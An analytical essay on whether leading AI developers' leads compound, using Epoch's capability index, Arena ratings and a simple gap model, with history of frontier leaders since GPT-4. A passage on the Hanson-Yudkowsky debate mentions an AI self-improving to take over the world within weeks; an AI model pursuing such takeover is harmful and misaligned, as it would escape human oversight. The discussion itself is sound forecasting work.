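# Convergence among leading AI developers since 2023, and what it shows about compounding leads

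## What a compounding lead is and how it would show in the data

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which are general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American developers. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other model matched it for about a year. Since then, competitors have usually matched each new best model within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, but that Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months, ranging from four to 14 months.

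People who follow the field call this bunching convergence. They disagree about what it shows, specifically about whether being ahead in AI makes a developer progress faster than its rivals. A lead that has this effect is a compounding lead. A runner may be fifty metres ahead because she is faster. If her lead were compounding, being ahead would also make her faster, and the gap would grow for as long as that continued.

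If leads compound, a few months' advantage at the right moment could put one company or country far ahead of everyone else. Some observers take the convergence since 2023 as proof that leads are not compounding. Others reply that the compounding they fear would come from AI systems doing AI research, which had hardly begun while the followers were catching up.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest measured capability at a given date. The lag is the number of months by which a follower trails the leader. The capability gap is the difference between them in points on some scale. Convergence means that the lag or the capability gap is shrinking. It matters which, because one can shrink while the other grows.

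### Increasing returns and where they might come from

In economics, increasing returns means that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. In a contest that runs over years, the relevant form is dynamic, meaning that a developer's past progress makes its next gain cheaper or quicker. A lead compounds only if the developer that made the progress keeps at least part of this benefit to itself. If every developer gets the same benefit at the same time, they all speed up and the distances between them stay the same.

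The most familiar way for a lead to compound is through user data and revenue, as with search engines and social networks. A better model attracts more users, whose questions, ratings and corrections become training material and whose subscriptions fund further development. There is at least narrow evidence that such data helps AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an analysis of Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The analysis found that extra data of the kind Arena collects can improve a model's results on Arena-style tests. It is much less clear how far such gains carry over to other work. Rivals with fewer users can also hire people to rate answers, and customers can switch to a better or cheaper model.

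A lead can also compound through capital and computing power. Investors fund the developer that looks likely to win, which uses the money to buy chips and train a better model. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so a richer developer can test more ideas as well as train a bigger model. Some inventions also help more at larger scale, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

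Some of that tenfold difference has causes other than being ahead. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, and would do so whichever country had the better models. Google owned vast data centers before it had a competitive chatbot. Advantages like these make a developer faster whatever its position in the race. Only the extra capital a developer gets because it leads counts toward a compounding lead, and that capital is hard to separate from the rest.

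The channel that worries people most is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing better AI. A better model writes more of the code, runs more of the experiments and perhaps proposes better ones, so the next model arrives sooner. This can happen inside one company, without customers or investors, using a model that nobody outside has seen. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from automated research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the gap in computing power did not.

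This channel is also limited, because once a developer sells access to its best model, rivals can use it to speed up their own research. The leader then keeps an edge only if it has something better in-house or the chips to run many more copies than anyone else can afford.

User data, revenue and capital have operated as channels since 2023, but automated research began to have a large effect only in 2026. A record that ends in 2025 is therefore a fair test of the older channels but a poor test of automated research.

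Catch-up works against all three of these forces. Followers read published papers, hire people who know how the leader works, and practise distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The further behind a follower is, the more it can copy. Whether a lead compounds depends on whether the three forces are stronger than catch-up, and the evidence consists mostly of scores on three scales.

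### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark makes a poor yardstick over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing many models and many benchmarks on a single line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, adapts a method from educational testing called Item Response Theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic formula:

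expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch's example compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual datasets and has a slope of 0.08, the same increase takes about 35 points.

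The formula also shows why raw scores can converge when capabilities have not. Models at 145 and 150 on the index have expected ARC-AGI scores of 48% and 72%. Models at 165 and 170 are also five points apart, but their expected scores are 98% and 99% because both are close to the benchmark's maximum.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, developers' names or training budgets, so the method does not build in any trend. To fix the units, Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a step from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

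Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies given the data and the statistical model. Scores also shift when Epoch adds benchmarks and re-estimates all the scores. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 in an Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025 to 146.5 in a later Epoch AI dataset that ran into August 2026.

### The Arena rating and the Artificial Analysis index

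Arena measures something else, namely which answers people prefer. A visitor types a request and sees two answers from unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one of them, or for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only afterwards learns the models' names. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents by people's votes in a similar way, derives the formula that turns a difference in ratings into a win rate:

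win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of the votes. With a 100-point lead, the higher-rated model should win 64%, as *RSI Arena* (2026) calculates for a scale of the same kind. With a 400-point lead, it should win about 91%. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in Stanford HAI's figures, which corresponds to an expected win rate of just under 56%.

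The ratings look like chess ratings, and at first Arena computed them as chess federations do, adjusting both players' ratings after every game so that recent games weigh more. That suits people, whose skill changes, but most models stay fixed after release. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the entire history of votes most likely. The method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the change, reports that it made the ratings much more stable. Since May 2025 the default leaderboard has also corrected for style, because voters like long and heavily formatted answers. The current ranking software from LMArena, the company that took over the site, reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

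Only differences between ratings matter on this scale, so adding 50 points to every model leaves each predicted win rate unchanged. This is mostly a strength when measuring a gap, because voters' standards can change without affecting which of two models they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters grew steadily harsher, and in fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The scale is less reliable for near-identical models, which *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that voters tell apart more sharply than the ratings imply.

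The index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is the simplest of the three: a weighted average of test scores. The version that its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes uses nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A coding test called FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%, for instance, so a model that scores 10 percentage points higher on it gains 1.5 points on the index.

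Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its index and sets their weights by hand, whereas Epoch estimates from the data how informative each benchmark is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects that a fixed average ignores how hard each test is, and reads the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. That seems fair. A follower can therefore catch up on one scale and stay well behind on another without either scale being wrong. Since the Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, a leader near the top also has less room to pull away than it would on the ECI, which has no maximum.

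### Months behind and points behind

The lag in months and the capability gap in points measure the same distance, and the pace of the frontier converts one to the other. Epoch AI put that pace at about 15 ECI points a year after April 2024, which makes a seven-month lag worth 8.75 points. If the frontier sped up to 30 points a year and the follower still trailed by seven months, the gap would double to 17.5 points, but a chart of the lag in months would stay flat.

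This matters for compounding leads because automated research would be expected to speed up the frontier. The lag could then hold steady while the capability gap grew. If the frontier doubled its pace, a follower that stayed seven months behind would face twice as large a capability gap. If the gap instead stayed at 8.75 points, the lag would halve to three and a half months.

The lag is the better unit for estimating how long the leader could pause for safety work without losing its place, while the capability gap is better for identifying what the leader can do that the follower cannot.

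A lag in months can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If a leader at 160 on the ECI has been gaining 15 points a year and a follower is at 151.25, the backward-looking gap is seven months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, the forward-looking gap is ten and a half months. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

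The gap is also harder to measure because developers release models every few weeks or months. The frontier therefore rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of them. An analyst can measure from the step above, from the step below, or between smooth lines fitted through both sets of models. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they also show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that they can hide a sudden break in the trend, which is how a compounding lead might first appear.

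The staircase also makes conversions between months and points unreliable. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI once reported an average lag of three months behind the frontier and a gap of around 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, it reported four months and 8 points. At a steady 15 points a year, 8 points would take more than six months. Uneven releases may explain the mismatch. Multiplying a lag by an average pace gives only a rough answer for real models, so it is safer to look at both measures.

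Whether a gap has grown can also depend on the units used to measure it. When the ECI was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose that correspondence held, and the leader could manage 20-hour tasks while a follower 7.5 points behind managed 7-hour ones. If both then gained 10 points, their time horizons would rise to 80 and 28 hours. The gap would still be 7.5 points on the ECI, but in hours it would have grown from 13 to 52.

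### A simple model of the gap

A small model helps illustrate what the data could and could not show. Its round numbers are not estimates.

Suppose a leader and a follower each have a pace of their own, in ECI points a year, which comes from their staff, chips and money. Each also gains speed from its own capability. The feedback is how much each extra point of capability adds to a developer's yearly progress. The follower has one extra source of progress, which is learning from the leader. The catch-up rate is the share of the gap that it closes in a year this way. Subtract the follower's progress from the leader's, and what remains is:

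yearly change in gap = (leader's own pace − follower's own pace) + (feedback − catch-up rate) × gap

In the simplest case, there is no feedback, the leader's own pace exceeds the follower's by 6 points a year, and the catch-up rate is 0.8. Copying closes more points per year when the gap is larger, and it offsets the leader's faster pace when the gap is 6 divided by 0.8, or 7.5 points. A smaller gap grows toward that value and a larger one shrinks toward it, so the leader stays ahead indefinitely but its lead does not keep growing.

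The next cases add feedback when the gap is 7.5 points. A feedback of 0.4 cancels half of the catch-up rate, so the gap at first widens at a rate of 3 points a year, then more slowly, and levels off toward 15 points. A feedback of 1.0 exceeds the catch-up rate, so each point of lead produces more new lead than copying takes away, and the gap never levels off. The table shows the gap in each case, with change accumulating continuously through the year.

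| Feedback | At the start | After six months | After one year | After two years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | no ceiling |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 25.9 | no ceiling |

The threshold is where feedback equals the catch-up rate, at 0.8 in this example. At the threshold, the gap grows by a steady 6 points a year. The lead compounds in the full sense only above the threshold, where the gap grows at an increasing rate. Below it, being ahead still helps the leader, but followers learn fast enough to keep the gap within bounds.

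A stable gap therefore shows only that feedback has so far been weaker than catch-up, not that feedback is zero. A gap that settles at 7.5 points is equally consistent with no feedback and a catch-up rate of 0.8, or with a feedback of 0.4 and a catch-up rate of 1.2. Even a shrinking gap is compatible with feedback. With a feedback of 0.4 and a catch-up rate of 0.8, a 20-point lead would fall toward 15, and an observer would report convergence throughout.

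A widening gap can also have more than one cause. If the follower's catch-up rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, perhaps because the leader had stopped selling access to its best models and distillation became harder, the gap would follow exactly the same path as it would with a feedback of 0.4. A large purchase of chips that raised the difference in own pace from 6 to 12 points a year would also take the gap to 15, but sooner. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence beyond the gap itself, such as how much faster the leader's researchers work with AI than without it, and who can copy what.

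The model leaves out that feedback and catch-up would change over time, that research may get harder as models improve, and that there are more than two developers. The point about thresholds does not depend on those details. A system can stay near a stable value for years and then leave it because one parameter has passed another, and its stability during those years does not show how close it was to that threshold.

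### How soon a reversal would be visible

Even if that crossing did happen, noise would make it harder to detect. In Epoch AI's data for the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The gap is about 5 points, and if the two errors were independent, its 90% interval would run from roughly 1 to 9. That interval is only a rough guide, because both models took some of the same tests and their errors are probably not independent.

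Comparing two such gaps at different dates adds their errors, so a change would have to exceed about 6 points to stand out from the error. In the illustration, the gap would take more than eight months to move that far with a feedback of 1.0, and over three years with a feedback of 0.4. Analysts who fit lines through many models can do better, but they need several releases from both sides after the change, and releases are months apart. A year is a reasonable guess for how long a strong reversal would take to detect, and a mild one could take much longer.

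Epoch AI, for example, looked for a change of pace in the best available score on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the top score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Even with 20 months of data after the break, the 90% interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. That was a large change in a single series. A change in the gap between two developers would be harder to measure, because the gap is the difference between two such series and is noisier than either.

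Developers can use their models internally before releasing them, which adds to the delay. Citing Anthropic's documentation, scaling01 notes that the company's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the official launch on April 7. During that time, a lead could have grown without showing up in any benchmark. If leads compound mainly through automated research, the unreleased model is the one doing that research.

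Strong feedback should also make the frontier accelerate, because in the simple model it speeds up the leader whether or not the follower keeps up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists detecting such accelerations as one use of its method, with the automation of AI research as the suspected cause. The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests a steady pace instead. In Epoch's later fit, the frontier advances by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A feedback of 0.4, with everything else constant, would have doubled that pace by summer 2026. Feedback that strong therefore looks unlikely for those two years, unless research was getting harder at about the same rate, which is entirely possible.

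Other evidence might arrive sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd regards an upward bend in benchmark results as the clearest signal, but he also looks at AI companies' revenue, their researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. Epoch AI has checked for acceleration on four measures of capability, including METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. Most of these measures track the whole field and would rise just as much if every developer sped up together. Researchers' productivity comes closest to measuring the feedback itself, and a developer can track it internally before the resulting model reaches any leaderboard.

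## 2023 to spring 2024: GPT-4 leads for a year and is then matched

### What people expected before there was data

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than the models on these scales. The British statistician I. J. Good gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

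In this argument, the loop starts only once machines design machines better than people do. Until then, people determine how fast machines improve. Good considered machines faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative. His argument doesn't involve rival developers, and it doesn't imply that a developer with a slightly better machine would widen its lead before the loop starts.

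In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom", as MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, describes the question. They later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Haggstrom (2013), Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that a spiral of self-improvement might produce an AI able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected the great change to come from software copies of human brains, which would transform the whole economy. A post on the economics site Econlib sides with Hanson in expecting any superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever moves first.

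Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether rivals could use each other's progress. Hanson expected projects that shared improvements to outrun any that worked alone, while Yudkowsky thought AIs built to different designs would have little to trade. Hanson's view implies that gains should spread between developers both before and after AI can do research. Yudkowsky's implies that this pattern would break when self-improvement takes off, and he has since written that his firm prediction concerns AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Several years in which the leading developers stayed close together therefore count only slightly against Yudkowsky's view, while a leader that pulled steadily away from 2023 onward would have counted more strongly against Hanson's.

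In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the disagreement into a comparison between the leading project's head start over the next project and the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the Cold War races he lists, the head start ranged from a few months to several years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it together without any getting far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

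Bostrom also identified a crossover, after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. His argument is no reason to expect a lag to grow before that point. Short lags are only partly reassuring, because their importance depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Seven months, the average lag for Chinese models since 2023, would be a decisive lead in a takeoff of three weeks but a trivial one in a takeoff of twenty years.

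### The "no moat" memo

Investors use Warren Buffett's word "moat" for whatever protects a company from its competitors. In early April 2023, a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) names as Luke Sernau, wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on May 4 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

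Sernau thought open source would win. Meta had released its LLaMA model in February, and the model's parameters leaked to the public within about a week. Hobbyists and academics then improved it using LoRA, a technique that trains a small correction to the original parameters without changing them. A correction can be up to several thousand times smaller than the table of numbers it modifies, so making one cost about $100 and took less than a day. Corrections can be stacked, which let one group build on another's work. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

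His evidence came largely from side-by-side comparisons of answers. Users rated Koala, a Berkeley model that cost $100 to train, at least as good as ChatGPT more than half the time. Vicuna, which cost $300, reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard in a test judged by GPT-4, though Sernau called that method suspect. He added that secrecy was hopeless while senior researchers kept leaving for other companies.

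The best reply came from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trained open models himself. In Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, he argued that the companies' moat was their users. As a rule of thumb, turning a raw model into a good assistant took at least 10,000 written answers and 100,000 comparisons between answers, all based on realistic requests. Such requests were hard to find on the open web, and only about half of those in collections of shared ChatGPT conversations were useful. Lambert guessed that Google and OpenAI each received perhaps 100,000 requests a day. Habit would also protect them, since people rarely switch to a product unless it is about ten times better.

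This is how user data could compound a lead, but the advantage could obviously spread to rivals. Rickard (2023), in *The New AI Moats*, pointed out that anyone can use one model to generate training data for another. Lambert knew this too, but concluded that if the open models had learned mostly from ChatGPT's answers, they depended on OpenAI more than it depended on them. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, because copying can bring a follower close to the leader without taking it past.

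Epoch AI's later scores suggest that the side-by-side comparisons overstated how capable the cheap models were. In its data of September 1, 2026, an April 2023 version of Vicuna scores 93.9, compared with 113.0 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 126.2 for GPT-4. Vicuna also scores below the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scores 99.9, though the error ranges overlap. Cheap training seems to have taught these models to sound like ChatGPT without making them much more capable.

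Sernau was right that OpenAI's lead would not last, but wrong about who would end it. The first open-weight model to score above GPT-4 was Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. It had 405 billion parameters and was built by Meta, one of the world's richest companies.

### GPT-4's year at the top

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Google's PaLM 2-L, released in May, scored 114.7, more than 11 points below GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 119.5 in July, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, reached 121.0 the following February. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then ended GPT-4's lead with a score of 126.5. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to February 29, 2024, so the lead lasted 352 days.

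GPT-4's lead lasted about a year, though its exact length is debatable. The version name of Claude 3 Opus is dated February 29, 2024, but Anthropic announced the model on March 4. Epoch's data also leaves out Google's Gemini Ultra, which reached subscribers in early February. Google reported that it beat GPT-4 on most of the tests with results for both models, and counting it would shorten the lead by about three weeks. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, and the 90% interval for each model is more than six points wide, so it is safer to say that Anthropic matched GPT-4 than that it passed it.

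Rivals caught up largely because OpenAI's released models barely improved on this scale. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 scored 126.0, and the Turbo of April 2024 scored 127.6. That last score was only 1.4 points above OpenAI's best 13 months earlier, even though the company had the most popular chatbot in the world.

That counts against the idea that user data quickly renews a lead, since OpenAI had far more of it than Anthropic did. It is weaker evidence against the idea that revenue renews a lead, because OpenAI had to spend its 2023 revenue on chips, staff and experiments before that money could produce a better model, and it made two large jumps in late 2024, with o1-mini and o1. OpenAI was also working on price and speed, which the ECI doesn't measure.

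The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two compatible readings of the record, that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that competition has become much fiercer since. The head start was real, since Google had more computing power than almost anyone and still needed about a year to catch up. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its public release. But the gap closed during that year, whereas it would have grown if being ahead had sped OpenAI up by more than its rivals gained from copying and catching up.

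### Seventeen new leaders, nine changes of company

As of June 2026, Epoch counted 17 models that had led the index since GPT-4. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and o1 stayed longest, at 98 days. The September data also shows 17 leaders, and the 16 that a later model had overtaken led for a median of 48 days.

The Decoder says the lead changed hands 17 times, which is true of models but not of companies. The table groups the leaders by developer, using the September scores.

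| Developer in the lead | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
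| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | 84 by September 1 | Claude Fable 5 |

The leading company changed only nine times. The other eight times the top model changed, OpenAI replaced its own model. Between the arrival of Claude 3 Opus and that of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led for 662 of 831 days, or 80%. The seven-week figure therefore makes OpenAI's position look more fragile than it was.

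OpenAI's repeated periods in the lead are consistent with a faster underlying pace of progress, with rivals catching up each time. They are weak evidence of compounding, because a compounding lead should have made these periods longer, and the last three lasted 194, 216 and 180 days.

Some of the changes in the lead are too small to mean much. When Claude Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index by 161 to 160. In the data behind Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again by 0.8. The order changed because Epoch re-estimated the scores, while the models stayed the same. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

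How long a model leads is also a poor measure of convergence, because it depends on how fast the whole field is improving. Epoch estimates that models without step-by-step reasoning improve by 6 points a year, and reasoning models by 14. A rival three points behind would need six months to reach the leader's current score at the slower pace, and less than three months at the faster one. That difference alone would shorten a 352-day lead to about 150 days. More frequent releases and a larger number of rivals presumably explain much of the remaining decline in how long leads last.

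### The first Chinese model to match GPT-4

Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. "Match" would be more accurate, because Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8 in Epoch's data from around the time of that analysis.

That date has since become less certain. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, slightly too far to count as a tie. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, and its Qwen2.5-72B became the first Chinese model to score higher in September 2024. China therefore took between 14 and 18 months to match GPT-4, depending on what counts as a match and which version of the index is used.

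The fourteen-month lag is the longest in Epoch's comparison of the United States and China, but the capability gap at the time was small. When DeepSeek-V2 appeared, the best American model was only three points ahead of it, because the frontier had barely moved in a year. China clearly overtook GPT-4 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, but by then the gap between the two countries had widened. OpenAI had released o1-mini a week earlier, and it was more than seven points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B.

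### Who fell behind

All these comparisons track whichever developer is closest to the frontier. A chart of "the best Chinese model" switches whenever another company does better, moving from 01.AI to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The line can stay close to the frontier even as most of the companies that were once on it fall behind.

Economists have faced this problem before. In 1986 William Baumol found that productivity in 16 industrial countries had converged strongly since 1870. Two years later, Bradford De Long objected that these were countries already known to have become rich. When he instead picked countries that had looked promising in 1870, most of the convergence disappeared.

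At the end of July 2024, Anthropic led the index and six other developers were within six points of it. The next table repeats the check for these seven companies, tracking how many points each one's best model was behind the leader.

| Developer | July 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
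| Google | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

The six developers behind the leader trailed it by an average of 2.9 points in July 2024 and 7.8 points in August 2026. Mistral accounts for much of the increase, but without it the average still rises from 3.0 to 5.4. The gap grew less when measured in months, because the frontier was moving more than twice as fast by August 2026. Google's 5.4-point gap in 2026 represents about as much time as its 2.8-point gap in 2024.

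An earlier starting date includes more companies that later fell behind. In late 2023 the Chinese startup 01.AI was level with Google, with its Yi-34B scoring 117.0 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 116.9. Google later led the index twice, but Epoch's table has no scores for 01.AI models after early 2024, or for Stability AI or Baichuan models after 2023. A missing score may only mean that nobody ran enough tests, but none of the three companies has been near the frontier since. In 2023 Lambert predicted that most of the newly funded startups would fail, leaving a few of them and the big technology companies entrenched for a decade.

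This matters especially for the capital channel. If leading brings in money and money buys progress, the companies that drop out should be the ones that cannot raise enough, and comparing only the survivors would miss that effect. Mistral and 01.AI fit this account, but Meta and DeepSeek do not. Meta had plenty of money and still fell 17 points behind. DeepSeek, on a much smaller budget, was more than 13 points behind in June 2026 but had caught up with Meta by August.

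## 2024 to early 2025: how followers caught up

A follower can narrow the gap by inventing better methods, learning the leader's methods, or training on answers from the leader's models. Epoch AI points out that only invention gives the follower much chance of getting ahead. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since a technique that makes everybody twice as efficient leaves a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged. The broadest reason followers reach a level of capability that only the leader once had is that reaching it keeps getting cheaper, but this too narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than the leader.

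### The falling price of a capability

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, while the computation needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates imply that the cost would fall about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

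Something similar happened with language models, where the computing power needed to match GPT-4 fell about sevenfold. GPT-4 took an estimated 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released 15 months later, took 3 trillion trillion and scored within half a point of GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025. Other developers may have done some of the computing, because the estimate for Qwen2 doesn't count the work behind any training text that other models wrote.

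### Why the leader can stay ahead anyway

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money a developer spends on computing power to train it. The function combines how many operations a dollar buys with how much performance those operations yield, and it improves over time. As it improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift in one curve, so they occur together unless something prevents this.

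Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points of capability, and that making methods ten times as efficient does the same. The leader has ten times the follower's computing power and scores 130 to the follower's 120. Once methods become ten times as efficient for both, the follower scores 130, the leader's earlier score, and the leader scores 140. If the leader has also tripled its spending on computing power, it scores nearly 145.

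So reaching GPT-4's level in 2024 was not in itself convergence, because a follower converges only if it gains more than the leader. Shared efficiency gains don't give followers that advantage, but they do keep a large difference in resources from turning into an ever larger gap. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, was surprised that open-weight models had stayed so close to companies with vastly more money and computing power. He tentatively suggests that each equal step in performance may require multiplying computing power. In the illustration, a tenfold advantage is worth 10 points at both the start and the end.

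The efficiency gain from GPT-4 to Qwen2-72B suggests that methods become ten times as efficient in about a year and a half. If budgets stayed fixed, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would trail by roughly that long. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Some of the difference may be because rival models' training runs often differed in computing power by less than a factor of ten, and because efficiency improved faster once reasoning models arrived. But followers probably had other help too.

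Pilz and colleagues discuss several conditions under which one of the two effects outweighs the other. One is a performance ceiling. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods barely help the leader at that task but still help everyone below it. A leader can also widen its lead by investing more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms and chip designs to themselves. In a footnote, the researchers add that sufficiently capable models could improve hardware and algorithms, making the developer that owns them more efficient. Through this automated-research channel, one developer could gain efficiency faster than the others, and the assumption that everyone gets more efficient together would no longer hold.

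### Published methods, new jobs and proof that something works

In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of its GPT-2 model. Four years later, its report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Other leading developers had also become reluctant to publish such details, and Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

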